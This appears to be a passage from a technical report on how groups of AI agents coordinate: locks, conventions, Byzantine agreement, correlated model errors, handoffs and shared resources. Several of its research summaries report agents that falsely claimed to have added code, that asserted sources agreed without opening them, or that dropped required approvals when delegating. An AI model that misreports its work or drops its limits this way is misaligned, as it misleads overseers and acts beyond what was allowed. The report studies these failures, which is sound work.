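A claim file is a simple lock, and this report earlier did not count git's first-come rule for claims as orchestration. One could object that git still settles a conflict between two agents, and that nobody could have known before the run which agent would win. The same is true of a program that takes a majority vote among members' answers, which this report counted as a partial orchestrator.

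The vote-counting program compares the members' results and selects one, while a lock doesn't compare tasks, agents or results and only enforces a choice that another member has already made. A lock would become a director if it rejected a claim because a different coder was better suited, or reassigned a task from a slow agent to a fast one.

Agents can even divide up tasks without a program that rejects competing claims. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), an agent claims a task by writing its name beside it in a shared document. It waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If its name is still there, it starts work. Otherwise, it looks for another task. The same rule resolves clashing entries in every copy of the document, so all copies end up with the same name.

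After claiming a task, an agent has to wait longer than an update takes to reach the other copies before it checks that its name is still there. Pugachev gives a typical delay of 50 milliseconds, but one update in twenty takes 200 or more, so in principle two agents could each see their own name on the same task and both start it. The rule also doesn't prevent conflicts between agents working on different tasks, which can still declare the same variable or make incompatible assumptions about a shared one.

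Pugachev ran six small programming tasks 50 times each with agents in parallel and 50 times in sequence, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The parallel agents ranged from 21% faster to 39% slower, depending on the task. They also wrote much more code on the complex tasks, so the slowdown can't be attributed to coordination alone. In every run, a separate agent first wrote an outline that split the job into tasks, so only the claiming of those tasks was undirected.

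Locks can also harm a group's work, even though they don't direct it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Agents of equal status used a shared file with a lock to see what the others were doing and claim tasks. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin's team then switched to a system that let agents read the file freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The team eventually had some agents plan for the others.

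Carlini's locks may have worked better partly because each covered a single task. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that agents in Cursor's group had to lock the coordination file itself, so they all queued for the same lock. The two projects also used different models, and Carlini put most of his effort into tests that guided the agents' next steps. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell from this comparison which ones mattered.

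### Convention: one rule from many encounters

Some coordination problems have several equally good solutions, and the members only need to pick the same one. For example, coders need to agree on whether a function returns an error code or raises an exception, but which one they choose matters less. A group can settle on a convention without a vote or a script if each member adjusts to the partners it happens to meet.

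Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024 preprint; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). A population usually had 24 agents, all running on the same language model. At each step, the program paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters as a "name". Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters. The prompt didn't mention a population, and no agent received a reward for wider agreement.

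At first the pairs mostly failed to match, because each agent had picked up different letters from different partners. Then one letter became more common than the others, and the whole population adopted it. This took about 15 population-wide rounds with three of the four models and longer with Llama 2, the least advanced. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged in a similar number of rounds.

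The mechanism is easiest to see in a version with only two letters, Q and M. An agent running on Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4% of the time after one success and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after one failure. Any small lead tends to grow because agents that use the more common letter succeed more often and so keep it.

The populations favoured M over Q, although the agents had no measurable preference in their first encounter. The preference appeared by the third encounter, when agents had a history to respond to. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next in 85% of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q in only 45%. Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias. A developer who tested one agent at a time, without any history, wouldn't find it.

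They also measured how many committed agents, which always used the other letter, it took to overturn a settled convention. The number depended on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. With Llama 3, one committed agent in a population of 48 (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker convention. At the other extreme, Llama 2 needed a majority of 67%. With Llama 3.1, the population gave up the weaker convention without any committed agents. For comparison, experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%.

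These models date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model could have quite different thresholds. Still, the wide range of thresholds means a designer can't assume that a convention is stable just because everyone follows it. Conventions also don't inherently favour the better option. If one error format is safer than another, the agents may settle on the worse one and then keep rewarding each other for using it. The experiment didn't mix models, so it doesn't show whether agents from different developers would converge.

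### Agreement among peers

Sometimes a group needs to make an explicit decision at a particular time, such as whether to release a new version. The members can vote, or exchange proposals until they all agree on one. Voting is simple if every member is reliable and every message arrives. Each member sends its vote to all the others, and they all count the same votes by the same rule, so no system has to do the counting for the group.

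It becomes difficult if a member can tell some of its peers one thing and the rest another. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals around a city who have to agree on a plan by messenger although some may be traitors. A "Byzantine" member is one that may behave in any way at all, through malice or malfunction. If $f$ members may be Byzantine and the messages are unsigned, the group needs at least

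$$n \geq 3f + 1$$

members to guarantee agreement.

Suppose one agent may be faulty ($f = 1$), and agent A has to pass on a decision, "release" or "hold". The sound members must all act on the same instruction, and if A is sound, they must act on the one A sent. With three agents this is impossible. Suppose A tells B to release, and C reports to B that A said "hold". C may be lying, in which case B must release, or A may have told C something different. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must release in both. By the same reasoning, C must hold if A tells it to hold, whatever B reports. A faulty A can therefore make B release and C hold by sending them different instructions.

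Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. A sends its instruction to B, C and D. Each of them forwards what it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three reports it has received. The table shows one case with a faulty D and one with a faulty A.

| Faulty agent | What A sends | B's reports | C's reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, which lies to the others | "Release" to all | Release, release, hold | Release, release, hold | B and C release |
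| A | "Release" to B, "hold" to C and D | Release, hold, hold | Hold, release, hold | B, C and D all hold |

In the second case, D has the same three reports as B and C. A's lie can determine the outcome, but it can't make the sound members reach different decisions.

The general bound follows from the case of three agents. Suppose some method let $3f$ agents tolerate $f$ faulty ones. Three agents could then each simulate $f$ of them. If one of the three were faulty, at most $f$ of the simulated agents would be faulty, which the method tolerates. So three agents could tolerate one faulty member, which is impossible.

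This kind of protection requires many messages. Passing on one member's instruction takes 9 messages with four agents and one possible fault, and 156 with seven agents and two possible faults. The method also assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver can tell who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. Lamport and colleagues show that unforgeable signatures remove the need for $3f+1$ agents, because C could no longer invent an instruction from A. Agents that can sign messages should therefore do so.

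The bound guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but not that language models will follow one when simply asked to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no stake in which number won, as long as one of them had started with it. In each round they exchanged proposals and reasons, then voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

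Only 41.6% of 600 runs without Byzantine agents ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller, Qwen3-8B. Groups of 16 reached valid agreement less often than groups of four. Failed runs usually ran out of time, and agents rarely settled on an invalid number. Warning the larger model's agents that some peers might be malicious, when none were, cut their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

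Agents in the naming game also had to choose an arbitrary item, and they did converge, perhaps because they didn't have to recognise that they had converged and vote to stop. Three of the game's four models were also larger. These were openly available models with 70 billion parameters (the learned values that determine a model's output), compared with 8 or 14 billion for the Qwen models. Stopping is one of the seven directing decisions, and it may be harder for peers to make than the choice itself.

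An ordinary program can handle much of the coordination. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Two malicious agents brought the group to 17 members, far more than the seven that the bound requires. Even so, in batches of ten trials at the standard settings, the honest agents agreed only one to seven times. The researchers then gave each agent a filter that sorted the proposals it received and removed the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in all ten trials. The filter also worked when the researchers set $f$ too high, so choosing $f$ requires only an upper limit on the number of faulty members.

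Each agent has its own filter and all apply the same fixed rule, so the filter isn't a director. But the test was favourable to the filter, because the malicious agents were instructed to push towards the ends of the range, and the filter removes those values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer adversary could get through by proposing plausible numbers. Both studies also used models far weaker than those that run coding agents in 2026, so their success rates aren't a reliable guide to current systems. Even with stronger models, where a simple rule can produce agreement, it is safer to have each agent's software apply the rule than to ask the models to negotiate.

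Plans and code are harder to filter than numbers because they can't be sorted from lowest to highest. Many agreement methods have a leader propose an answer and the others vote on it. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), several faulty leaders in a row can badly delay such a group, and a majority may accept a mediocre answer because the leader proposed it. In the paper's design, some agents write answers and others score them. The group combines the scores by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so a few extreme scores have little effect. This lets the group compare numbers instead of plans, but it works only while a majority of the scoring agents are honest, and it can't correct an error that most of them share.

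## Systems that do the same job

Members that can replace one another give a group spare capacity and let it check an answer by voting. But they also tend to pick the same task and make the same mistakes. How serious these problems are depends on what the members share besides the job, which may include the model, the information they work from and the people they rely on.

### When two systems are equivalent

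A specification sets out which situations a system has to handle and which results are acceptable in each. Let $X$ be the set of situations, $R(x)$ the acceptable results in situation $x$, and $r$ the required reliability. A system $A$ meets the specification if

$$\Pr[A(x) \in R(x)] \geq r$$

where $x$ is a random situation from $X$. Two systems are functionally equivalent under a specification if both meet it. They can still give different answers, because $R(x)$ may contain several, and one can be more reliable than the other as long as both reach $r$.

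In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines, but each passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, so by that standard they were equivalent. In a million further tests, one program failed 9,656 times and six never failed.

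Systems can therefore be equivalent without being identical. Two copies of one model may not be equivalent if their instructions differ. If one copy has instructions to prefer short functions and the other to write more comments, they are equivalent, because either could take over the other's tasks. The repository's coder and security reviewer are not equivalent, even when both run on the same model. In that case they share the model's blind spots, so the reviewer may miss the very mistakes that the coder tends to make.

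Models from two makers are equivalent in a role if both meet its specification. Whether they fail on different inputs has to be measured separately.

Two identical pricing agents that serve rival firms are harder to classify, because whether they are equivalent depends on the specification. If it requires only prices that raise the owner's profit, they are equivalent, and either firm could have installed either copy. But once they are running, neither can take over if the other breaks down, because each uses its own firm's costs and works for its own firm's benefit. A specification that names the principal makes them non-equivalent, and is the right one for judging whether one member can cover for another. The general specification is more useful for predicting whether they will react alike, which affects how their prices move together.

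Biologists have separate words for like and unlike parts that do the same job. Redundancy means that parts with the same structure do it, such as a person's two kidneys. Degeneracy means that parts with different structures can do it, as when shivering muscles and brown fat both produce heat. A disease of kidney tissue can damage both kidneys, whereas a muscle disorder leaves the brown fat working. Copies of one model are redundant in this sense, while people who combine two makers' models are hoping for degeneracy. (Muscle and brown fat still depend on the same blood supply, so even they can fail together.)

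### Duplicated work

Suppose ten interchangeable coders face ten tasks. They all choose at the same moment, at random, without seeing one another's choices. Each coder has a 90% chance of passing over any particular task, so all ten pass over it with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The expected number of tasks that at least one coder picks is

$$10\left(1 - 0.9^{10}\right) \approx 6.5$$

If ten coders each pick one of ten tasks at random, they leave about 3.5 tasks untouched on average and waste the work of about 3.5 coders. In larger groups with as many tasks as members, the share of tasks covered falls slightly, towards $1 - 1/e$, or 63%. The group of ten would need about 29 random picks on average to cover all ten tasks.

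Coders that all use the same rule to find the best task do far worse, because all ten choose the same one. Language-model agents probably fall in between. If half of all picks go to one task and the rest are spread equally over the other nine, ten coders cover about 4.9 tasks on average. Carlini's agents got close to the worst case when they reached the Linux kernel and all ran into the same bug.

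Sampling a model's output more randomly may not make it much more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues, who found that code from a language model varied less than the code in its training data, and that changing the prompts or sampling settings did not solve the problem.

Letting the coders see one another's choices helps. Suppose that when several coders pick the same task, one keeps it and the others choose again at random from the unclaimed tasks. After this second round, the group covers about 8.9 tasks on average. But the coders need some way to decide which one keeps the task.

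### Breaking a tie between identical members

Identical members can't always settle this by reasoning. Dana Angluin, a computer scientist, showed in 1980 that in some networks it is impossible for identical members to elect a leader if they follow a deterministic program and have no identifiers. Suppose ten such members form a ring, each linked to two neighbours, and work in step:

1. All ten start in the same state, since they have the same program and the same information.
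2. They all send the same messages to their neighbours.
3. They all receive the same messages, so their programs put them in the same next state.
4. This repeats at every step. If one member ever declares itself the leader, the other nine do so at the same moment.

Likewise, telling each copy of an agent to pick a task that no other copy will pick does not help if every copy arrives at the same choice.

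Identifiers solve the problem. If the coders are numbered from 1 to 10, each can take the task with its own number, and together they cover all ten tasks without a leader. The coder with the lowest number could also become the leader and assign the work, but the group would then have an orchestrator.

Randomness also works. Suppose each coder volunteers with probability 1/10, and they all see how many have volunteered. The chance that exactly one does so is

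$$10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.39$$

If nobody volunteers or several do, they try again, and on average they need about 2.6 rounds.

Most groups of agents already differ in some way that lets them divide tasks. Pugachev's agents wrote their names beside tasks, and Carlini's relied on one agent's claim reaching git before another's. Copies with the same prompt, the same information and no random sampling are closest to Angluin's conditions, so their designer should at least give each one a different number.

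### Why voting needs independent errors

Duplication is useful when the aim is to catch mistakes. Suppose five systems answer the same yes-or-no question, and the group adopts the majority's answer. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{5-k} \approx 0.9\%$$

Now suppose that in 2% of cases something makes all five fail together, for example a misleading sentence in a document they all read. In the other 98%, they err independently at a rate of 8%. The chance of a wrong majority is then

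$$0.02 + 0.98 \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.08^{k}\, 0.92^{5-k} \approx 2.4\%$$

Each system alone is wrong 9.8% of the time, slightly less often than before, but the vote fails almost three times as often. The shared cause accounts for over 80% of these failures. With a hundred systems, independent errors would almost never produce a wrong majority, but the shared cause would still make the vote fail 2% of the time.

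This is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a flaw, an input or a resource. The cause need not defeat every member at once. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a model in which questions vary in difficulty and a hard question raises every member's chance of error. If $\alpha$ is each member's accuracy and $\rho$ measures how far the members find the same questions hard, then as the group grows, the error rate of a majority vote falls only to

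$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members that are right 90% of the time, this floor is about 0.5% when $\rho$ is 0.25 and 3.5% when it is 0.5. At $\rho = 1$, it is 10%, so voting brings no gain.

### Programs written independently

Knight and Leveson ran their experiment to test whether independently written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several versions of a program run and vote on the result. The engineers assumed independent failures when they estimated the method's reliability.

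The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. All 27 programs passed over 99% of the million tests, and 23 passed over 99.9%. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on each of two tests, eight programs failed.

Programs from both universities shared mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain the result. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

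Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

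Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three, the average fell to 131, and more than two-thirds of the groups had no failures. These are large gains, but independent programs with the same failure rates would have averaged less than one failure per group. The gains are also relative to the average program, and a user who could identify the best program might not need the vote.

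The two teams disagree about the cause. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which they took unchanged from the original experiment. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was not to blame, since an earlier project had already exposed its ambiguities. The cause matters for groups of agents because a mixture of models can't correct an instruction that misleads them all.

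### Errors that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured shared errors across more than 350 language models. One dataset contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

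Models could agree on a wrong answer without sharing a flaw if that answer is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this with a baseline that accounts for how attractive each wrong answer is. The cause of the agreement matters to someone who wants to improve the models, but a vote fails whenever most members choose the same wrong answer.

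Errors in the answer key can also make good models appear to share mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checks for this in questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly mistaken, and removing them changed the average error on each item only slightly. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. A second answer therefore adds more information if it comes from a different model, but much less than it would if its errors were independent.

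Other measurements agree. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three makers answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models answering questions about images together have the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters.

These studies used different measures and many small or older models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere between 3% and 8%. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, including a vote, must fail at least this often, because it cannot succeed when every answer is wrong.

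Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine this rate. To see why, suppose models A, B and C face four equally common kinds of question. The table shows two ways their errors might be distributed across these kinds.

| Kind of question | Models that err in pattern 1 | Models that err in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W | A, B and C | A and B |
| X | A | A and C |
| Y | B | B and C |
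| Z | C | None |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as if any two models' errors were independent. Yet the majority is wrong on a quarter of the questions in pattern 1 and on three-quarters in pattern 2. All three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in pattern 1 and never in pattern 2. A designer therefore has to test the whole group to know how well a vote will work.

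### Monoculture collapse and conformity bias

Reid and colleagues (2025) describe two ways members can come to share an error. Monoculture collapse happens when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Conformity bias happens when agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, which produces a false consensus.

If five coding agents running on one model review a change with a kind of security flaw that the model doesn't recognise, all five approve it without ever communicating, a failure called monoculture collapse. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that engineers can't simply multiply the reliabilities of such agents, because agents on the same model tend to fail together. Splitting the work into writing and checking doesn't remove the problem. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one language model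 to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

A monoculture can also harm people outside the group. In a simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, 20 firms each chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent.

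Conformity bias requires communication. Suppose the five coders have different blind spots but post their verdicts one after another on a board that all can read. The first coder wrongly approves the change and the others defer to it, so their unanimous approval carries no more information than one coder's opinion. If each coder is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote would be wrong 0.9% of the time, but a group that always copies the first verdict is wrong 10% of the time.

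Mixing models reduces monoculture but does little against conformity, because agents on different models can also defer to the first verdict. Hiding the verdicts until everyone has submitted one prevents conformity but leaves the shared blind spots. In Salemi and colleagues' blackboard, for example, the helpers can't see one another's answers. However, this also stops members from correcting one another's obvious slips before the answers are in. The group can still correct some of them by discussing the verdicts afterwards, provided it keeps the original ones. A record of which members changed their verdicts also lets a designer see whether the discussion corrects errors or spreads them.

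### When diversity helps and what it costs

Mixing different systems helps most when they fail on different inputs, have similar accuracy, and the group can recognise a right answer when it has one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why the last condition matters. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote usually couldn't pick out the model that was right.

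Diversity may be more useful to coding agents, since tests can sometimes pick out the one working program among several. But every member then depends on the same tests, and a mistake in them can let a bad program through no matter how many models tried the task.

The members' accuracy matters as well as their diversity. When Chen compared groups of similar quality, a diverse group did better than one with highly correlated errors. But overall, combining models rarely beat using the best single one unless the question contained a strong clue about which model to trust. Weaker members add errors to a vote, and these can outweigh the benefit of diversity.

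Adding a completely different kind of system to the group may help more than adding another language model. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend placing simpler systems around AI components as guards. Some of these guards are conventional programs that engineers can check thoroughly. In the repository, a short program that blocks any change to the password file doesn't share a language model's misunderstandings, although it can only block those changes.

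Two diverse systems can also be useful without a vote if there is a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway installation in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs' results differed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected the control system for the slats and flaps, and the aircraft could still land safely using backup procedures. Such an arrangement only has to detect that something is wrong, not decide which program is right, but it misses any error that both programs make.

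*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of $N$ independent versions at around $N$ times that of a single version, and adds that language models have made each version much cheaper. Somebody still has to run every version, though, and update them all when the specification changes. Agents on different models may also find it harder to settle on common conventions.

### Waymo's vehicles in the San Francisco power cut

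Similar systems that rely on the same limited resource can fail together even when each does its own job properly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. That day, 829 of Waymo's driverless taxis drove in the affected area. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes also request confirmation from a remote team that it is safe to proceed.

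The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most got through the junctions. But the power cut also caused many of them to request confirmation at about the same time. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the vehicles are designed to wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, and the team took longer to respond. Some vehicles stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

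The delay can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Consider a hypothetical team that can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, each vehicle waits briefly, if at all. If twelve arrive each minute, the backlog after an hour is 120, and the next vehicle waits twelve minutes. Asking when in doubt is a sensible rule for one vehicle, and the team can answer quickly as long as different vehicles are in doubt at different times, but the power cut put many in doubt at once.

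The vehicles were a group in the sense used here because one vehicle's request could delay the answer to another's. Using vehicles from several makers would not have prevented the backlog if they had all relied on the same team.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area between noon and 11 pm. It says that over 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and that not all the stops were related to dark signals. In its filing, Waymo plays down the effect on emergency services and mentions only two cases in which emergency workers moved a vehicle by hand. The city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), reports at least four. It also reports that a disabled Waymo vehicle stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two and a half hours, and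 spent most of that time on hold.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that it can't use its records to separate the vehicles' effects from those of the power cut. One incident happened too early for the backlog to explain it. At about 2:20 pm, firefighters had to move a Waymo vehicle near the burning substation.

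Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the vehicles there more context and reduces their need to request help. This makes the remote team less of a bottleneck but adds another input that the vehicles share. If Waymo marks the wrong region, every vehicle there will have the same wrong information.

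## Systems that do different jobs

Members with different jobs can't cover for one another. Suppose each member of a group is available 90% of the time, and they fail independently. At least one of three interchangeable coders is then available 99.9% of the time, but a coder, a tester and a security reviewer are all available at once only 73% of the time.

Specialists may also be unable to check the work they rely on. For example, a reviewer may not have permission to run the tests, so it has to trust the test report. A second coder could check the first coder's work by redoing the task and comparing the results.

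### Flow, shared resources and fit

Malone and Crowston described several kinds of dependency in 1994. In later work with colleagues, they reduced these to three basic types, all of which occur in the repository:

- Flow: one activity uses what another produces. The tester can't start until it has the coder's change.
- Sharing: several activities use the same limited resource. The tester and the reviewer both need the only test server, and a security scan by one slows the other's tests until they time out.
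- Fit: several activities each produce part of one result. The database may store email addresses in lower case while the login page compares them exactly as typed. Each part passes its own tests, but a user who types a capital letter can't log in.

A handoff manages flow, and a lock or a queue can manage sharing. Fit is harder to manage because the parts can all look finished until somebody combines them. The coding agents that Khatua and colleagues tested were better at sharing than at fit. Pairs had merge conflicts 29% of the time when an agent sent a plan in its first message, compared with 52% otherwise. But the messages that prevented merge conflicts didn't raise the success rate.

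### Information lost in a handoff

An agent that hands over work has to guess what the next agent needs to know. The receiving agent can't easily notice an omission if the rest of the message makes sense. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team in which a phone agent didn't tell its supervisor agent what format a username had to have. The supervisor didn't ask. Its repeated attempts to log in all failed, and the team never completed the task.

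Restrictions are especially easy to lose because the work can go ahead without them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. When agents delegated part of a task, they often dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as a price ceiling or a required approval. In the repository, "add the password reset, but ask before changing the users table" might reach the coder as "add the password reset". The coder could then follow its instructions and change the table without asking.

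Each agent in these runs acted for a different principal and had private files, so the results may not apply to a group with one owner. But many of the scenarios were cooperative, and one firm's specialist agents can also have separate files and permissions. Reid and colleagues describe a human-resources agent that has to coordinate with an IT agent and a finance agent when it processes a new employee. If it passes on the person's name and start date but not that they are a contractor, the IT agent may grant too much access.

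### Wrong assumptions about other members

Reid and colleagues use "deficient theory of mind" for cases where an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do. This can happen even if the handoff was complete. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find the underlying causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent hadn't done what it had promised. Only 26% were breakdowns in communication itself, such as a question that the other agent never answered.

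Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange from these runs. Agent A warned agent B that adding A's code to B's branch would cause a merge conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's code. In another run, an agent promised to put a check at the start of a function and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program had no such check. Its partner couldn't have known the check was missing, because the agents worked on separate copies.

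Agents can also be wrong about who has which information. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents ask others to analyse files that only the asking agent had. Some of the others pointed this out, while some answered anyway, using what they could infer from their instructions. One agent was wrong about its own abilities. It reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a script.

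### Work that nobody owns

When a group divides a job by specialism, some tasks may not be assigned to any system. For example, the coder writes each change, the tester tests it and the reviewer reads it, but perhaps none of them is responsible for checking that the login page and the password-reset email work together. Each can do its own job well and reasonably assume that another system will do the check.

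Requests for information can also go unmade or unanswered when no agent is responsible for them. In some of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a lead agent prepared a legal document while specialist agents held some of the sources. The lead could list the specialists and message them at any time, but no agent had the job of asking for documents or making sure that answers arrived before the deadline. Whether the lead asked depended mostly on whether it had been told in its instructions that another agent had the missing documents. In one antitrust case, the lead wrote that an expert's report was "not provided", when an agent it had never contacted had the report. Lead agents also submitted their work before others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

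### Errors passed on as facts

Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. No single part seems to have failed, since the procedure is real, the model describes it accurately apart from its date, and the technician has no reason to doubt it. An error can travel down a chain like this because each member passes on a conclusion without the evidence the next one would need to question it.

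Even a small error rate adds up over a long chain. Suppose a job takes ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance that all ten steps are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

Now suppose that a checker examines the work after step five. It detects 80% of faulty first halves and never rejects a good one. After each rejection, the group redoes the first five steps and submits them again. The chance of getting five steps right in one attempt is $q = 0.95^5 \approx 0.774$. The chance that the work is right when it finally passes the check is

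$$\frac{q}{q + 0.2\,(1-q)} \approx 0.945$$

The last five steps have no check, so the whole job succeeds with probability $0.945 \times 0.774$, or about 73%. A perfect check in the middle would raise this only to 77%. The table compares other positions for the same imperfect check.

| Where the group checks | Jobs that succeed | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60% | 10 |
| After step 5 | 73% | 11.1 |
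| After step 10, redoing the whole job if it fails | 88% | 14.7 |
| After steps 5 and 10, each check covering five steps | 89% | 12.2 |

Checking twice achieves about the same success as one check at the end, with less repeated work, because the group finds early errors before it builds on them. (This ignores the cost of the checks.)

These figures hold only if errors are independent, which is unlikely when the agents run on the same model. If shared weaknesses concentrate the errors in the same few jobs, more than 60% of jobs will succeed at the same error rate per step. But a checker running on the same model will probably miss more of the errors. If it detects only 30% of faulty first halves, the midpoint check raises success from 60% to just 64%.

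In practice, agents often don't check each other's claims. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another's factual claim. One lead agent wrote that four news outlets agreed, with "zero contradictions", without opening any of the pages. It relied on text that another agent had quoted. When an agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the rest of the group accepted this and stopped trying. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which agents estimated a probability in sequence. The later ones gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

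Khatua and colleagues explain the failures they saw in almost the opposite way. They suspect that training has made models reluctant to rely on claims they can't verify, so a coding agent doesn't adjust to work it can't see in its partner's copy of the code. Both accounts could be right if agents readily accept facts they need for an answer but are slow to change their plans because of what a partner says, though neither team tested this.

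Errors do the most damage when nobody can detect them quickly. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual because programs can test the output automatically. In law, a qualified person has to assess the work, and in long-range planning there may be no correct answer to compare a plan with.

### Conflicting objectives under one owner

Agents can work against one another even when one organisation owns them all and each follows its instructions. Reid and colleagues call this "mixed motive dynamics". Suppose the coder is told to finish as many changes as possible, and the tester is told to let no fault through. A hasty change takes the coder one hour and the tester three. A careful change takes the coder two hours and the tester one. The careful change saves the group an hour, but a coder that counts only its own time will choose the hasty one. Better communication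 wouldn't help, because the coder would make the same choice even with an exact figure for the tester's time. The owner has to change the coder's objective, for example by including the tester's hours in it.

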